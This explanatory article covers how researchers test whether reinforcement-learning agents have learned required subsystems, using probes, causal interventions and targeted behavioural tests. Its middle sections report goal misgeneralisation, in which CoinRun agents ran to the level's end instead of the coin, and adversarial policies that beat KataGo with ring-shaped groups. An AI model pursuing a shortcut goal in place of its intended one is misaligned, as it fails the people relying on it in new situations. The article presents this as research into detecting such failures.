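# Checking whether reinforcement-learning policies have learned the subsystems a task requires

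## What it means for a trained policy to contain a required subsystem

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and driving systems, and to refine large language models.

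Most tasks people want to automate contain several smaller jobs. A robot that delivers parcels in an office building has to keep a map, track its battery and yield to people in the corridors. If it is rewarded only for deliveries, it can score well while neglecting one of these jobs, or while doing it only in the places where it was necessary during training. A trained agent's score therefore doesn't show whether it has learned each job. Researchers have tried to check this by testing behaviour, proving theorems about what competent agents must have learned, and looking inside the network.

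### States, actions and policies

A reinforcement-learning task is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a current account. At each time step the environment is in some state s. For the delivery robot, the state includes its position, its charge, the parcels on board and the location of every person and open door. The agent takes an action a (drive forward, turn, stop, dock at the charger) and receives a reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π is the rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

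The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards discounted, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a parcel that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 as much as one that arrives now. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

Different policies lead the robot into different states. The visitation distribution (Chen and colleagues use the term occupancy distribution) measures how often each state comes up:

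d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

The sum adds up the probability of being in state s at each time step t, discounting later visits in the same way as later rewards. The factor 1 − γ makes the values total 1 across all states. The crowded lobby has a value near zero under a policy that takes the service lift and a large value under one that cuts through the lobby. Expected return equals the average reward under this distribution, divided by 1 − γ. The reward from states that the robot rarely enters therefore has little effect on the expected return, unless it is very large.

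In this description, the policy has access to the whole state. A real robot has only cameras, wheel sensors and a voltage reading. A person behind a closed door is part of the state but doesn't appear in any of these observations. In practice, a policy is a function from observations to actions, often with a memory of earlier observations. This function is nearly always a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. The numbers the units produce on a given input are the network's activations.

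### Two ways to build the robot

An engineer could build the robot from three modules. A mapper turns camera images and wheel movements into a position on a floor plan. A battery monitor estimates the remaining charge and compares it with the distance to the charger. A people detector overrides the drive command when someone is about to cross the robot's path. Each module has a defined input and output, so the engineer can test the battery monitor on a bench without the robot.

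The alternative is end-to-end training, in which a single network maps sensor input to motor commands and is trained only on reward. Designers may still divide the network into blocks, with one meant for vision and another for memory. But *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) points out that nothing in the training forces a block to learn its intended role, or only that role, and that it is difficult to check whether it has. In such a network, a subsystem is whatever part of the computation does one of the required jobs, whether or not it matches a block in the design.

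Subsystems can form without anyone planning them. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes agents that sensed only their own motion and had to reach a target at a given distance and direction. Their networks had general-purpose parts and no built-in bias towards mapping. The agents succeeded about 95% of the time in new environments and drew on memories of roughly 1,000 past steps. The experimenters found maps in those memories, along with neurons that detected collisions. The maps were selective and depended on the task, so they probably differed from the floor plan an engineer would have drawn.

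### When a task requires a subsystem

If the voltage of the robot's battery hardly drops until the charge is almost gone, the robot can stand in the same corridor in two runs, with the same camera picture and voltage reading, but need to act differently. In one run, it left the charger ten minutes ago and should continue its round. In the other, it left three hours ago and will be stranded unless it turns back now. If the policy's memory were also the same in both runs, it would choose the same action, or choose among actions with the same probabilities, and do badly in at least one run. Any policy that reliably succeeds in both must therefore have different memory contents in the two runs.

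A task requires a subsystem when every policy that succeeds across a stated range of situations must perform that subsystem's function in some way. This gives no reason to expect a separate module, or a number inside the network that represents percent charge. If the robot draws power at a steady rate, it can track its charge by counting steps since it last docked. If the range also includes ramps and heavy parcels, the count fails because two runs of equal length can leave different amounts of charge. If the robot docks after every delivery, it may not need to track charge at all. Features of the surroundings can also replace an internal subsystem, as when painted lines to every desk let a robot find its way without a map.

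A single policy that succeeds at a task without doing a subsystem's job refutes the claim that the task requires that subsystem. Designers who draw on experience to list the parts a system needs usually have no proof that every part is necessary.

A proof exists for one kind of subsystem, a world model, which approximates the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent must have learned a world model if it achieves a varied enough set of goals with several steps in sequence, with a bounded shortfall against the best possible agent. The result holds whatever the agent's architecture or training, but it depends heavily on the range of goals. If an agent pursues only goals that its next action can reach, no procedure can recover anything informative about those probabilities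 from its policy, even if the agent is optimal. The proof also assumes that the agent observes everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that observe only part of their environment, which is closer to the delivery robot's case.

Conant and Ashby's older theorem is better known but shows less. They claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that the original proof covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity. Their own theorem covers every successful regulator, but its model is something that an observer attributes to the system, and it may be trivial. The claim that a robot must have a model of the building therefore means little until someone specifies what the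 model has to get right.

### Four claims about one subsystem

If a manufacturer says its robot has learned to yield to people, that could mean several things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of the others.

| Claim | What it means for yielding | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The robot slows or stops when a person is about to cross its path | Staged encounters that isolate this one job |
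| Readability | The network's activations carry recoverable information about where people are | A probe, which is a small model trained to predict people's positions from the activations |
| Use | The network's choice of action depends on that information | A causal intervention: change the information inside the network and see whether the driving changes as predicted |
| Scope | Behaviour, readability or use holds throughout a stated set of states, such as every corridor at any hour | Measures of coverage (the share of the set that tests have examined) and certificates (proofs or statistical bounds for the whole set) |

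Correct behaviour can have the wrong cause. A robot that always drives slowly along the main corridor at lunchtime, whether or not anyone is there, will pass any test run there at that time. This is a shortcut, a habit that earns reward without doing the job. A network can also use the required subsystem and still behave badly, for example by responding to people but braking too late.

Researchers have worked hardest to separate readability from use. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things one might mean by saying that an internal state represents something: the state carries information, the information is useful for the agent's goals, its format is one that later stages could process, and the system actually uses it. In their example, the brain of a rat searching a maze for food may carry details of the walls' texture in an easily readable form,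 though these details normally don't help it find the food. Conversely, the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but a simple linear readout cannot recover it until the brain has processed the signal further. A probe that finds nothing may therefore just be too simple.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), which concerns software for recognising the intentions of drones, turns the gap into a formal proposition. There exist a representation φ, a classifier f and a readout R such that R recovers some quantity M from φ, and yet

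P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) = P(f(O) | do(M = m₂)) for all m₁ and m₂.

Here O is the observation, and do(M = m) means that an experimenter sets M to the value m instead of waiting for it to occur. So R can read M, but forcing M to change does not change the classifier's output. This would happen in the robot if one group of units tracked people perfectly, no other units responded to people, and every connection from that group towards the motors had a weight of zero.

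Interventions can test directly whether a policy uses a component, but their results also need careful interpretation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish finding that a component matters from explaining what it does. If an experimenter switches off some units and the robot stops yielding to people, those units might encode people, or they might control braking in general. To tell which, the experimenter needs to make predictions in advance, for example that disturbing a signal about people will change how the robot drives near them but not how it docks.

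The effect of disabling a component can overstate or understate the component's importance. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. The sudden silencing had also disrupted downstream circuits, which made the region look more essential than it was. In artificial networks, other components can partly compensate for a removed one, by an amount that varies with the input, so a weak effect does not show that the removed component was unused.

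Each of the other claims needs a written scope that states which situations it covers. A probe that works on daytime recordings supports a claim of readability only for daytime, and an intervention in ten corridors supports a claim of use only in situations like those ten. Without a written scope, readers can't tell whether a collision in an unlit storeroom counts against the manufacturer's announcement.

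### Why a network is harder to inspect than a program

A reviewer can usually tell whether hand-written software contains a battery monitor by searching the source code for the function, seeing which other functions call it, and running it alone. A policy trained end to end has no such function to look up.

Single neurons are seldom meaningful, so Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, looked for larger groups. They trained small policies, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, to reach targets on tiny grids and, in some versions, to avoid moving obstacles. During training they penalised connections between distant neurons. Separate modules emerged, though return fell moderately. One module handled left and right movement, and another handled up and down. An engineer might have expected one module for finding the goal and one for avoiding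 obstacles. In the obstacle tasks, stronger penalties also shifted the networks towards information about the goal and away from information about the obstacles, so making a policy easier to inspect can change which jobs it does.

A network's behaviour does not determine its internals. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses a network with two linear layers, whose output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from W₁x to QW₁x but leaves every output the same. Braun and colleagues could even arrange the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved the task. In some solutions, the hidden layer also carries task-irrelevant input that the second layer cancels, so a probe could read information from the hidden layer that has no effect on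 the output. However, a network that must tolerate noise in its own weights has to adopt representations that reflect the task, while tolerating noisy inputs imposes no such constraint.

Strict causal tests can fail to single out one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried only two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly under intervention, each in several locations. Many different sub-networks also reproduced the network's output without error. It is unclear how far these results carry over to large policies.

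Someone checking for a subsystem may not need to know exactly which algorithm the policy uses. For example, they can test whether the robot takes account of its charge without deciding between a countdown and a running total, provided that both predict the same driving when the charge changes. Hu and colleagues also cite cases in which a circuit's algorithm stays fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. This is a reason to look for what the subsystem does before looking for particular neurons.

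A more serious difficulty is that a network may do one job in several unconnected ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a network that draws a symmetrical skull, one pixel at a time. Conventional training usually leaves it with uncorrelated pathways for the two sides, which become evident only when someone perturbs the weights. The delivery robot could likewise yield to people from the left through one pathway and to people from the right through another. An experimenter who finds the left-hand pathway, and confirms by intervention that the robot uses it, still has no evidence about how the robot handles people from the right.

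## Why a high score does not show that a subsystem was learned

Suppose two versions of the delivery robot drive identically, except that version A stops when someone steps out of a doorway in front of it and version B doesn't. Only A has learned to yield, but an engineer who compares their average returns will probably see no difference, because people rarely step out.

### How little a rare situation changes the average

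Let p be the probability that someone steps out during an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. Let C be the most that mishandling the encounter can cost. The two versions drive identically up to that moment, so p is the same for both, and in episodes where nobody steps out they have the same average return. Writing J for a version's average return over all episodes and G for its return in a single episode,

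J_A − J_B = p × (E[G_A | someone steps out] − E[G_B | someone steps out]) ≤ pC

If someone steps out in 1 of 10,000 episodes and failing to yield costs 100 points, the averages differ by 0.01.

Returns also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with yielding, such as how many parcels are waiting. If their standard deviation σ is 10 points, the number of episodes the engineer needs from each version to detect a difference δ is roughly

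n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² = 2 × 100 × 7.84 / 0.0001 ≈ 16 million

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution. They correspond to a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A robot that completes 100 episodes a day would need about 430 years to complete the required number.

In a test of 1,000 episodes, there is a 90% chance that nobody steps out, and in that case the two versions have the same expected score however large the penalty for collisions. An engineer who ignores returns and instead puts a statistical bound on the rate of failures to yield needs far fewer episodes, but an encounter still happens only about once every 10,000 episodes.

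A few trials with a person (or a padded dummy) in the robot's path are enough to show whether it has learned to stop for people. Even if version B stopped half the time for unrelated reasons, it would have only a 1 in 32 chance of stopping in five trials out of five. A test aimed at one subsystem needs few trials because it raises p to 1.

The average can also rank the worse version higher. If version A sometimes brakes for coat stands as well as people, and loses 0.02 points per episode by doing so, its average return is 0.01 lower than B's. Training that optimised the average closely enough would then favour B, the version that runs into people.

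The value of p depends on where the robot works. In a hospital where someone steps out in one in ten episodes, the same two versions would differ by an average of 10 points per episode. A score from the office is therefore poor evidence of how the robot would perform in the hospital, even if the robot itself does not change.

### Easier games that trained agents fail

In the robot example, training occasionally includes the encounter. In other tasks, a shortcut works in every training episode, so relying on it never lowers the agent's score. An experimenter then has to change the environment so that the shortcut no longer does the job. But if the change also makes the task harder, a lower score may reflect only the added difficulty.

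In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by making the tasks easier. They used the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari 2600 games for testing reinforcement-learning agents. The games' source code isn't public, so they changed values in the console's memory while a game was running. Their suite, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations across at least 33 games. Some change colours, while others remove enemies or stop moving objects.

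In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The opponent's paddle height is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, and an agent can position its own paddle by following it. To remove this cue, the experimenters located the memory cell that controls the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the cell showed that the ball was travelling towards the agent, they overwrote the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, which held the opponent's paddle still while the ball remained visible.

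The experiments included six kinds of agent that learn from screen images (DQN, C51, i-DQN, M-DQN, PPO and IMPALA) and several object-centric agents, which receive a representation of the objects on screen. Each agent trained on the original game for 200 million frames and then played the variations without further training. The main comparison covered 17 games and 32 variations, with 30 episodes per game and at least three random seeds.

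The scores below are for PPO, which used the same small image-processing network as most of the others, and IMPALA, which used a more complex one. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the scores.

| Game | Change | PPO, original → changed | IMPALA, original → changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent's paddle stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing | Player's figure is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
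| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped at the edge | 31 → 39 | 33 → 11 |
| Breakout | All blocks red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |

Every kind of agent did significantly worse over the whole set of variations, although some individual scores held steady or rose. IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert human players. Among the object-centric agents, SCoBots, which use symbolic descriptions of objects, had the smallest overall fall, at 20%. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the network's design affected adaptation more than the training algorithm did.

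To check that the changes left the games no harder, the researchers recruited 128 people through an online platform. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, was tested on it for 15 minutes, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. The researchers avoided professional gamers, who might do well at any video game, so their scores would reveal little about adaptation. The players kept up their performance on many of the variations and adapted far better than the agents did.

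The Pong result is good evidence of a shortcut. The agent could still see the ball and its own paddle, and had lost only a cue that the task doesn't require, but it went from winning comfortably to losing heavily. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, would not have revealed this shortcut. For PPO agents playing Pong, they highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that tracks the ball.

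In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who scores by punching enemies, collecting fruit and reaching her joey. When the enemies are removed, she can walk to the joey safely, yet the PPO and IMPALA agents scored nothing. Either they had never learned a route to the joey, or their route worked only when enemies were present. This failure could not be predicted from the score on the original game, which was more than 13,000 for PPO.

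Colour changes are harder to interpret because a Boxing agent whose own figure turns red may still have a sound strategy but no longer be able to locate its figure on the screen. A PPO agent given binary masks of the objects instead of the coloured image scored 96 with either colour. Its score still fell to −65 when the two boxers swapped starting positions, so removing one shortcut had left another in place.

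The two Freeway variations differ only in where the cars stand, but the agents rank in opposite orders on them. An evaluator who tried only one variation would draw the wrong conclusion about either PPO or IMPALA. A single altered environment can reveal a failure, but doing well in it is weak evidence that an agent has learned to judge traffic.

### The coin at the end of the level

An earlier experiment with the platform game CoinRun made this kind of failure widely known. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on automatically generated levels where the coin was the only source of reward and always lay at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the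 agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

The agents still got past the obstacles, so they had kept their skill but used it to go to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They counted these episodes separately from those in which the agent died or got stuck, a difference that an average score would not show.

The agent could complete every training level by running right, so it could get a perfect training score without having a coin detector.

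Even a score on the altered levels can be misleading, because a player who runs right will often hit the moved coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time, while a baseline agent collected it 55.50% of the time. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and not any learned tendency to look for coins.

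A shortcut can survive even if it doesn't match the reward perfectly in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed the reward. They had learned a habit that suits a shortage of keys and did not adjust it when keys were plentiful.

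### Ring-shaped groups in Go

Agents that have mastered their task can also fail this way. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A good player has to judge which groups are in danger. KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights.

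The first adversary induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that blocked such passes. In ordinary games without search, the protected version won 456 of 1,000 against the unprotected one. These results did not reveal that the unprotected version would lose almost every game to a weak player who knew the trick.

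They repeated the attack on the protected version, and the new adversary exploited a more serious weakness. KataGo would build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups and fail to defend the ring until the adversary was about to capture it. The adversary won all 1,048 test games against the protected version when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much it looks ahead. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary also won 72% of games against the original version with 10 million visits per move.

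The adversary did this even though it loses to amateurs. Human experts can learn its strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs. Self-play probably produced very few games decided by a threatened ring, so mishandling rings had almost no effect on KataGo's average results. An opponent who knows about the weakness can create a ring in nearly every game, which makes p close to 1.

### Whether broader training data removes the problem

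These agents may have trained on too narrow a range of situations, and the CoinRun results support this explanation. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it, and Langosco and colleagues found that more randomisation helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

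These improvements came from a small difference in return. The coin is worth 10 points, and 2% of levels are altered. If an agent that always runs right still hits a randomly placed coin about 55% of the time, it loses only about 0.09 points per level, averaged over all levels. An evaluator could easily miss a difference that small, but training includes enough levels for it to affect what the agent learns.

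The kind of variety in the training levels matters more than the amount. CoinRun's levels differed in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. The agents went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. Placing the cheese randomly within a larger region during training helped, but the agents kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

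A designer who has identified a shortcut can therefore often remove it through training. *HackAtari* (2024), an earlier paper on the Atari suite, confirmed that agents can be trained as well as tested on the modified games. If a person were placed in the robot's path in 2% of training episodes, the difference between versions A and B would rise from 0.01 to 2 points. Fewer than a thousand episodes of each version would then be enough to tell them apart.

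It may be possible to do this with less supervision. In *CoinRun*, an agent built with a method called ACE kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, without any information about reward there. It turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. But someone still had to supply levels where the coin was not at the end.

Attempts to repair KataGo had less success. From December 2022, its developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions containing threatened rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the repaired versions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One exploited a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits per move.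 Another won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits per move, using an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough repair of their own, alternating for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. Adversarial games made up 18% of KataGo's training data in each round. With a modest amount of search, the final version reliably beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But the ninth adversary, which was trained against that final version, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The repair had therefore made some attacks much harder without eliminating the whole class of attacks.

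The weakness might also have come from the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which lacks this local structure. It reached roughly the level of top human players but still lost 78% of games to an adversary that used rings. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it.

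To a person, the different kinds of ring are almost the same problem and about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's training on one kind did not carry over reliably to the next. This suggests that KataGo had learned to handle particular families of positions but still lacked a general way to tell whether a ring is in danger. More examples can improve the score on those families without teaching the policy that general subsystem.

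The Go and CoinRun results differ partly because the repairs were tested differently. The CoinRun experimenters knew which cue was at fault, varied it in training, and tested on random variations of the same cue. In Go, after the repair was complete, the adversary searched for a failure among an enormous number of possible positions. Nobody in an office is searching for the encounter that the robot handles worst, so the Go results probably overstate how often a repaired robot would fail there.

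Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took much less computing power than finding it. In their nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. They suggest that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make it fully robust, and that training against a varied population of opponents might uncover exploitable weaknesses automatically.

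## Behavioural tests aimed at a single subsystem

A targeted test starts from a named subsystem. The experimenter works out how an agent that has the subsystem would act differently from one that does the task without it, then sets up situations where the difference would appear. By contrast, the adversaries that beat KataGo found its weakness by searching, without anyone first naming the part of Go it had failed to learn.

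### Building a test from paired situations

To test whether the delivery robot yields to people, an engineer needs two situations that differ only in what should make it yield. In both, a person comes out of the same doorway at the same distance from the robot, but in one they walk into its path and in the other they turn and walk away along the wall. A single encounter isn't enough, because a robot that always brakes at doorways would pass it too.

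For safety, the engineer may prefer a padded dummy in some trials. The robot has never met a dummy, so it might stop merely because the dummy looks strange. Standing the dummy against a wall, well clear of the robot's path, tests for this. Before running any trials, the engineer writes down what each kind of robot would do:

| Situation | Robot that yields | Robot that brakes at doorways | Robot that stops for unfamiliar things |
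|---|---|---|---|
| Person steps from a doorway into the path | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
| Person steps from the same doorway and walks away | Drives on | Stops | Drives on |
| Dummy slides into the path, far from any doorway | Stops | Drives on | Stops |
| Dummy stands against the wall, far from any doorway | Drives on | Drives on | Stops |

The four rows together separate all three robots, though no single row does. The predictions have to come first because someone who has already seen the results can usually think of a reason a robot with the subsystem would have produced them.

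The table also makes it easier to see that a robot that stops for anything moving into its path would match the yielding robot in every row. To tell them apart, the engineer would need another pair, such as a person and a sheet of newspaper blowing across the corridor. A pass is evidence only against the shortcuts that someone thought to include in the test.

### Changing one cause at a time

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of reasoning into a formal procedure in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. They ran each trained agent in a simulator that could rewind an episode, change one thing and let the agent continue. Their environments were small grids, and they estimated most probabilities from 1,000 runs.

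One environment was a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. In agent A's training, the type of floor (grass or sand) always indicated which arm held the reward. Agent B trained on every combination of floor and arm. In mazes like those A trained in, both agents found the reward about 99% of the time. When the experimenters then placed the reward without regard to the floor, B still reached it in 99.6% of runs, but A went to the correct arm only about half the time.

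Let T be the arm the agent chooses, R the side the reward is on and F the type of floor. The probability that the agent goes left when an experimenter puts the reward on the left is

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f)

For an agent that only follows the floor, the first factor is 1 for one type of floor and 0 for the other. Each type comes up half the time, so the sum is 0.5. In the original mazes, a reward on the left always came with the floor that sent A left, so A looked as competent as B. When the experimenters changed the floor instead, A's choice followed it at least 98.7% of the time, while B's choices stayed close to an even split.

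A second experiment tested memory in two agents, one whose network had an internal memory and one whose network had none. A patch of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor indicated which way to turn at the far end, and the agents could see only one square around themselves. Both turned the correct way in at least 97% of runs. The agent without a memory walked along the wall on the side where it would later turn, so its position preserved the direction of the turn. When the experimenters pushed the agents across to the opposite wall, the agent with a memory still reached the reward in 99.6% of runs. The agent without one succeeded in 10.7% of runs with one cue and 0.4% with the other.

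Behavioural tests can also show that an agent lacks a subsystem it doesn't need. In a room with a key and a door, an agent trained only with the door closed collected the key in 99.6% of runs even when the door was open. An agent trained with both open and closed doors collected the key almost every time the door was closed, but only about half the time when it was open. Both agents reached the reward in about 98% of runs or more. Since the first agent succeeded while ignoring whether the door was open, the task does not require checking the door.

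Déletang and colleagues also trained an agent to collect rewards in a room, always placing them in the southern quarter during training. The agent then collected 98.6% of rewards in the south, 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. With results this uneven, an analyst would do better to divide the intended scope into regions and estimate success in each.

These experiments worked well partly because the candidate shortcuts were easy to see. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right hypothesis can take a lot of work, and that it is unclear how to automate the search. They also did not quantify the uncertainty in their estimates, which matters when the failure is rare.

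### Requirements for playing Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A player who knocks a tunnel through the wall can send the ball into the space above, where it quickly removes many bricks. Mnih and colleagues, who developed an early Atari-playing agent, speculated that a high-scoring agent was learning to do this on purpose.

In *TOYBOX*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) presented a way to test such claims. HackAtari alters the memory of the original games, whereas ToyBox reimplements the games so that an experimenter can export the full state, edit it and resume play from there. Foley and colleagues trained two agents with a version of PPO. The agent trained for 10 million steps averaged 407 points and the one trained for 50 million averaged 777, out of 864 for clearing both levels. Each test gave an agent one life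 and the equivalent of four minutes of human play, with 30 trials per condition.

To test whether the agents could aim, the experimenters left a single brick standing and measured how long an agent took to hit it, repeating this for every brick. Median times ranged from 20 to 400 steps. Some bricks may be harder to reach than others, but bricks in mirror-image positions should be about equally hard, and the times were not symmetric. The agents therefore probably had no general ability to aim.

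The agents did better at returning a ball launched at an unfamiliar angle. The longer-trained agent cleared the level at least once from every launch angle except horizontal, where the ball never reaches the bricks or the paddle. Its average was lower for steep launches because it sometimes bounced the ball straight up and down in the centre of the screen without making progress.

For the tunnel test, Foley and colleagues removed all but one brick from a tunnel and checked whether the agent would finish it, again repeating the test across the wall. The agents kept hitting the ball to the same places whatever the layout. The 10-million-step agent favoured the right side and the 50-million-step agent the centre column. They rejected the hypothesis that their agents seek out tunnels. Mnih and colleagues had speculated about a different agent, which might have passed, but the result shows that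 an agent can score 777 points and dig tunnels in one preferred place without looking for the quickest tunnel to finish.

### Rules for an agent that plans

Some agents choose actions by tree search. They predict what would follow from each of several moves, then from the moves after those, and compare the outcomes. An experimenter can test such an agent's predictions as well as its actions. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) did this in *Beyond Value* by adapting CheckList, a method for testing language software on many examples generated from templates.

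The tested agent played Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players buy buildings that produce troops to attack each other's bases. The agent used a learned model of the game to look two steps ahead. Testers wrote rules to flag predictions that the model should never, or hardly ever, make. Some rules describe impossible states, such as troops of a type that no building produces. Others describe impossible changes, such as a base regaining health. Symmetry rules compare paired situations. If the top and bottom halves of the map are swapped, the predictions should swap too.

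The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against various opponents. Its developers examined one that it lost, which contained 103,520 predicted transitions. In 26,540 of these, about a quarter, the agent predicted that the enemy's top base would gain more than 5 points of health, which cannot happen. At the final decision, 611 of 3,680 predicted states contained an immortal, a type of troop, without a building to produce it. Only two predictions in the whole game broke the same rule for a cheaper troop. The developers suspected that the agent had seen too few immortals in training, because it rarely bought them.

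Seven graduate students who had taken a reinforcement-learning course, but had never seen the game, then tried the method. After a half-hour tutorial, they spent the rest of a two-hour session writing rules. Of their 126 rules, 98 followed from the game's constraints, 12 described things that would usually be true, and 16 were wrong. About two-thirds of the 110 usable rules were not variations on examples the students had been shown. Many revealed that the agent was predicting a win or a loss that was no longer possible.

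These rules test the agent's knowledge of the game more directly than its scores do, and newcomers can evidently write them. However, a violation shows only that a prediction was wrong. The agent might have chosen the same action with a correct prediction, and to find out, developers would have to correct the prediction and rerun the search. The error rates also come from a game chosen because the agent lost. The method requires search trees whose states people can read, which, as Lam and colleagues note, excludes agents such as MuZero that search over learned internal representations.

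### Training on a new task as a test

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used a different kind of test, in which the agent continues to learn. They trained teams of simulated hiders and seekers in a world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes, and seekers learned to climb over walls with ramps. They then trained these agents further on five new tasks. For comparison, they trained two other networks on the same tasks, one from scratch and one that had first learned to explore unfamiliar situations.

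Three tasks concerned memory and counting. In one, the agent watched boxes move left or right and had to report how many had gone each way. In another, it had to find a box, lock it and return to where it started. In the third, it had to lock several boxes in an order it had to discover. The two construction tasks were to move boxes to marked positions and to build a shelter around an object.

Hide-and-seek training helped with both locking tasks and with moving boxes to marked positions. It did not help with counting or, more surprisingly, with building a shelter, which hiders had often done in the original game. The experimenters conjectured that the agents could reuse what they had learned about recognising features of the scene, but had learned their skills in a tangled form that further training could not easily adapt.

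Because the agents kept training, a high final score would not show that they had the subsystem at the start, so the relevant evidence is their lead over the comparison networks. A missing lead is also ambiguous, since agents that can build shelters only when hiding from someone could have produced the shelter result.

### Looking for hidden objects

A person who sees a ball roll behind a screen expects it to still be there. Psychologists call this object permanence, and have developed tests for it in infants and animals over about a century. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a simulated 3D arena for giving similar tests to artificial agents. Its general collection contains 900 tasks, including a level devoted to object permanence and working memory. *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues, 2022) presents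 a larger battery for object permanence alone.

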